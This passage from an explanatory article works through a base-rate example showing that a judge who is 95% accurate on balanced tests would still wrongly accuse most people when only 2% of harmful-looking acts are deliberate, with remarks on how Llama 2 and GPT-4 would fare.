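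### If two acts in a hundred are deliberate

A hypothetical example shows the general cause of that fall. Suppose a judge, human or machine, reviews 10,000 acts that look harmful, of which 2% are deliberate and the rest are mistakes. The judge correctly identifies 95% of the deliberate acts and 95% of the mistakes.

| | Judge calls it deliberate | Judge calls it a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 200 deliberate acts | 190 | 10 |
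| 9,800 mistakes | 490 | 9,310 |

The judge calls 680 acts deliberate, and only 190 of them are. As a formula, the chance that an act is deliberate, given that the judge says so, is

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28.

So about 72% of the people this judge accuses made an honest mistake, even though the judge would score 95% on any test. A test with equal numbers of deliberate acts and mistakes is still the right way to measure the two error rates, but working out how often an accusation will be right also requires the proportion of deliberate acts where the judge will work. If 20% of the acts were deliberate, 83% of the same judge's accusations would be right.

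Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. A program that always answered "mistake" would judge 98% of these acts correctly, more than the careful judge, but would never find a deliberate one. Llama 2's bias towards "didn't know" would also score well in such a population, simply because most of the acts are mistakes. GPT-4 lost points on the faux pas test for being cautious, but its caution seems more reasonable here, because "it is unclear" is a fair description of a 28% chance.

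To be right in nine out of ten accusations while still catching 95% of the deliberate acts, the judge could wrongly accuse only about 21 of the 9,800 people who made mistakes, an error rate of 0.2% instead of 5%. A test with a few dozen stories is too small to distinguish those rates.

If a second judge of this quality agrees that an act was deliberate, and the two judges' errors are unrelated, the chance that they are right rises from 28% to 88%. Asking the same model twice adds much less, because whatever misled it the first time is still in the file.
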